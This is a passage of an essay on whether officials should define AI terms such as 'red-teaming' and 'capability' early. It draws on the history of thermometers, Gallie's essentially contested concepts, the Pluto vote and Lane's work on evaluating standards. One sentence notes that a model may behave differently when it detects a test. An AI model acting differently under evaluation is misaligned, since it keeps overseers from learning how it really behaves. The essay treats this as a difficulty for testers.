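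The choice of liquid made a large difference. A set of lecture notes on Chang's book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, gives these readings in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

An official could have declared mercury the standard. Everyone would then have known which number to write down, but not whether mercury expands evenly.

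The French physicist Victor Regnault asked instead whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other even when the density of the air inside them varied. This gave Regnault a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't show that they were right.

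Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to investigate, and use what they learn to correct it. The first standard of temperature was how warm something felt. People accepted early glass tubes of liquid as indicators of temperature because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. But someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, feels cold in one hand and warmth in the other. The tube gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, so scientists came to trust it over the sensations they had first used to judge it.

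This history supports writing definitions early, provided that people keep testing them. Red-teamers could easily copy Regnault's check by having several teams apply the same written method to the same model and compare results. If one team found a success rate of 2% and another 40%, the method wouldn't yet be a measuring instrument, even if a standard called it one. The EU code's requirement that evaluations be reproducible comes close to this check, but the American definitions of red-teaming include no similar requirement.

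AI testers do have a harder job than Regnault had. Water boiled the same way throughout the decades physicists spent improving thermometers, but developers replace their models every few months, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Revising a definition also doesn't always improve it. Chang recalls psychiatrists in despair because each edition of their diagnostic manual changed the categories, which made them wonder whether the categories described anything real. He suggests looking for convergence, where each correction builds on the last and the results become more stable. If the results never stabilize, the starting point may have been unworkable, as it was for alchemists who hoped to make gold.

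### Gallie on words that people will always dispute

Some words may never acquire a settled meaning in this way. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship in a game like skittles, where one team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone may admit that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams can still believe, with good reasons, that their own side plays better. Gallie thought that arguments about art, democracy and social justice work like this.

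Gallie describes an essentially contested concept as a term of praise for something complex, whose parts people rank differently and whose best form changes with circumstances. People who use the concept know that others dispute their usage. They also share an original example, and their rivalry plausibly improves the thing they are arguing about.

"Red-teaming" fits this description fairly well. Companies use the term as praise, and people trace it to military exercises. A good exercise combines realistic attackers, independent testers, effort and wide coverage, but official definitions rank these differently. For example, NIST's cybersecurity entry requires an adversary, while CISA's requires an outsider. An official definition can make one version dominant in practice. Companies may adopt it because it appears in a NIST glossary, without accepting that it is the best account of red-teaming.

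Gallie considered the objection that rival users of a word may only imagine that they are talking about the same thing. That could be true of red-teaming. If everyone said "adversary simulation" for imitating an attacker and "flaw-finding" for the broader search, some of the argument might stop. People would then have a clearer dispute about which activity deserves more money.

"Capability" is not an essentially contested concept in Gallie's sense. Testers can investigate whether a model can help design a nerve agent under stated conditions, and saying that it can is not praise. Gallie contrasted contested concepts with scientific theories, most of which eventually suffer a "knock-out". Calling capability essentially contested should not shield a poor benchmark from criticism.

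In *When I say … essentially contested concept*, Bowker and Atkinson (2026) apply Gallie's idea to medical education. They argue that the field's long search for agreed definitions is largely misdirected and that the profession should learn to compete over its concepts well. This is good advice for researchers but less helpful to a regulator, because a company facing a fine is entitled to know in advance which meaning applies.

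### The vote on "planet"

In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union settled the disputed meaning of "planet" by a vote. The year before, astronomers had announced the discovery of Eris, a body beyond Neptune about the size of Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris wasn't. Under the union's definition, a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a "dwarf planet". Only a few hundred of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted.

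The vote changed Pluto's official label, and textbooks went from nine planets to eight. Astronomers on both sides broadly agreed about Pluto's orbit and its neighbours, so the vote didn't end a factual dispute. Research on Pluto continued. NASA's New Horizons probe, launched seven months before the vote, photographed mountains of water ice and a vast plain of frozen nitrogen there in 2015. Alan Stern, who led the mission, still calls Pluto a planet, as do many planetary geologists, who care more about what a body is like than about what shares its orbit. Scientists therefore use "planet" in two senses, which causes little confusion because they all know about the disagreement.

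The definition also leaves out the thousands of planets that orbit other stars. Astronomers went on finding them anyway.

The vote did prompt some research. The phrase "cleared the neighbourhood" was vague, since Jupiter shares its orbit with thousands of asteroids. In 2015 the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot proposed a test that uses a body's mass, its orbital period and the mass of its star to calculate whether it could clear its zone. The eight planets pass easily and Pluto fails. This is a small example of a definition changing what someone published, probably for the better. It is harder to know whether the vote discouraged any projects, because there would be no record of them.

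Definitions of AI terms can change behaviour more than the definition of "planet" can. Developers can be fined for breaking rules that rely on these definitions, and where a category depends on compute, they can change a model's category by using more or less of it.

### Define now or wait?

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report that the economist Julia Lane wrote under an agreement with NIST, makes the usual case for early standards. NIST's plan for AI standards lists terminology and testing methods among the subjects that most urgently need them. Lane argues that shared terms could reduce misunderstandings, so that ideas spread faster and cost less to use. For example, an engineer writing a program to match names across databases might find a better technique than the usual one in a standard list. A widely accepted standard also saves companies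 from designing for several, which helps small companies most.

Official definitions also provide legal certainty, because a company can plan around "more than 10^25 FLOP" much more easily than around "among the most advanced". Red-teaming reports are easier to compare if they all give the number of tries and the threat model under the same headings. Officials can also revise a definition that turns out badly.

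Waiting to define these terms also has a drawback, because companies will define them in their advertising if nobody else does. An early draft of *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) describes AI standardisation as a "trailing edge function", meaning that products usually reach the market first. Customers may therefore be buying these products before scientists think the terms are ready to be defined.

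ISO and IEC's own account of what a standard is provides a good argument for delay. As Lane quotes it, a standard should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology, and experience". Researchers have no such results on how to measure a capability. According to NIST's plan, relatively few of SC 42's projects have focused on measurement, and none has dealt with monitoring AI's effects on society. The committee is therefore agreeing on terms before anyone knows how to measure much of what they describe.

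Sara Hooker's objection to fixed compute thresholds is similar. A figure such as 10^25 looks like a scientific finding, although officials chose it. Once companies have built contracts, software and compliance departments around a number, changing it is expensive, and those companies may resist. A law that relies on a benchmark also gives developers a reason to raise or lower their scores on it, and less reason to study harms that no benchmark covers. Lane adds that governments can use technical standards to keep out foreign competitors.

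The weakest part of the case for setting definitions early is the promise to revise them later. SC 42 started work on the generative AI amendment to its vocabulary 22 months after publishing the original. More than four years after the original was published, the amendment is apparently still a draft. The EU's 10^25 threshold was also unchanged in late July 2026.

Much of the disagreement disappears if officials treat reporting terms differently from pass marks. A standard that requires testers to state how many times they tried each prompt does little harm even if researchers later find a better method, because the information remains useful. A threshold or pass mark is riskier because it assumes an answer to a question that researchers are still studying. A regulator that needs a number immediately can make it a presumption, as the EU did. It could also have the number lapse on a set date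 unless officials renew it, which the EU did not do.

### How could anyone measure the effect of a standard?

Lane writes in a 2024 draft that very little research in any field has examined whether standards achieve their goals, and that most of it is descriptive. For new technologies such as AI, such research is even scarcer or nonexistent. Lane quotes NIST's observation that most standards bodies "do not track the impact of their standards once completed". One reason is that many people treat publication as the goal.

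Lane proposes evaluating standards with the methods economists use for social programmes. Evaluators would first write down how a standard should work: experts contribute time and research, the committee publishes a document, companies adopt it, and their products become safer or more trusted. They would then measure each step. They could measure adoption through downloads, citations, surveys and the number of laboratories accredited to carry out a test. They could also check whether companies' published reports follow the standard, which would be more informative than counting downloads because a company can download a document without following it.

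The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the standard. Suppose ISO and IEC publish their red-teaming specification, TS 42119-7. Among companies that adopt it, the share of reports that state a threat model rises from 20% to 50%. Among companies that don't, it rises from 15% to 35% over the same period. The second group suggests that much of the increase would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is:

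(50 − 20) − (35 − 15) = 10 percentage points

Even that could be too high, because companies that volunteer for a standard may already be more careful than the rest and improving faster. Lane's draft gives the example of LEED, a green building standard. The companies that helped write it and adopted it early probably differed from others, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect.

Another method on Lane's list compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. The EU's compute threshold provides such a cutoff. If developers tested models at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP much more thoroughly than models at 0.9 × 10^25, the legal category would be a likely cause. Outsiders' estimates of compute are too rough to make this comparison. The Commission has better figures, but even it would have to allow for cautious companies that deliberately stayed just below the threshold.

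Lane advises evaluators to start collecting data before a standard takes effect. TS 42119-7 isn't out yet, so researchers still have time to record how companies currently describe their red-teaming. Collecting these descriptions needn't cost much, because the reports are already public. Lane acknowledges that nobody has applied this approach to standards, though it is well tested elsewhere.

### Has any definition distorted AI research?

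Official definitions may have distorted research in psychiatry. In 2013 Thomas Insel, the director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, announced that the institute would steer its research away from the categories in psychiatry's diagnostic manual. He complained that researchers had been rejecting possible biological signs of illness because they didn't match an official category. If he was right, categories written mainly to help psychiatrists agree on diagnoses had also affected which discoveries researchers accepted.

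There is no comparable evidence for AI. The idea that compute thresholds influence how developers train models is still a prediction. The broad American definition of red-teaming may have encouraged companies to use the word for cheap automated tests, but Feffer and colleagues found that usage was already very mixed when officials wrote the definition. NIST's guidance on benchmarks is still a draft and dates only from January 2026, so it has had little time to change how anyone tests models.

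The clearest changes so far are in the wording of official documents. NIST now writes about "SI-driven uplift" because of a presidential order. Carvao (2025) argues that renaming the US AI Safety Institute marked a move away from long-term risk and towards innovation and speed. If so, the new name reflected the change in priorities rather than causing it.

Lane's work on measuring standards contains a less obvious example. The November 2024 draft discusses how an evaluator might find out whether AI standards reduce "bias", for instance in hiring software. The version NIST published in January 2026 has almost the same passage but replaces "bias" with "systematic errors". The terms aren't equivalent, because a program that misreads every CV longer than three pages makes a systematic error but may treat men and women alike. An evaluator who followed the new passage could measure such errors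 without comparing groups of applicants, although a later example in the report does mention errors that differ between populations. Leaving out that comparison would be a distortion, but no evaluator is known to have done so yet.
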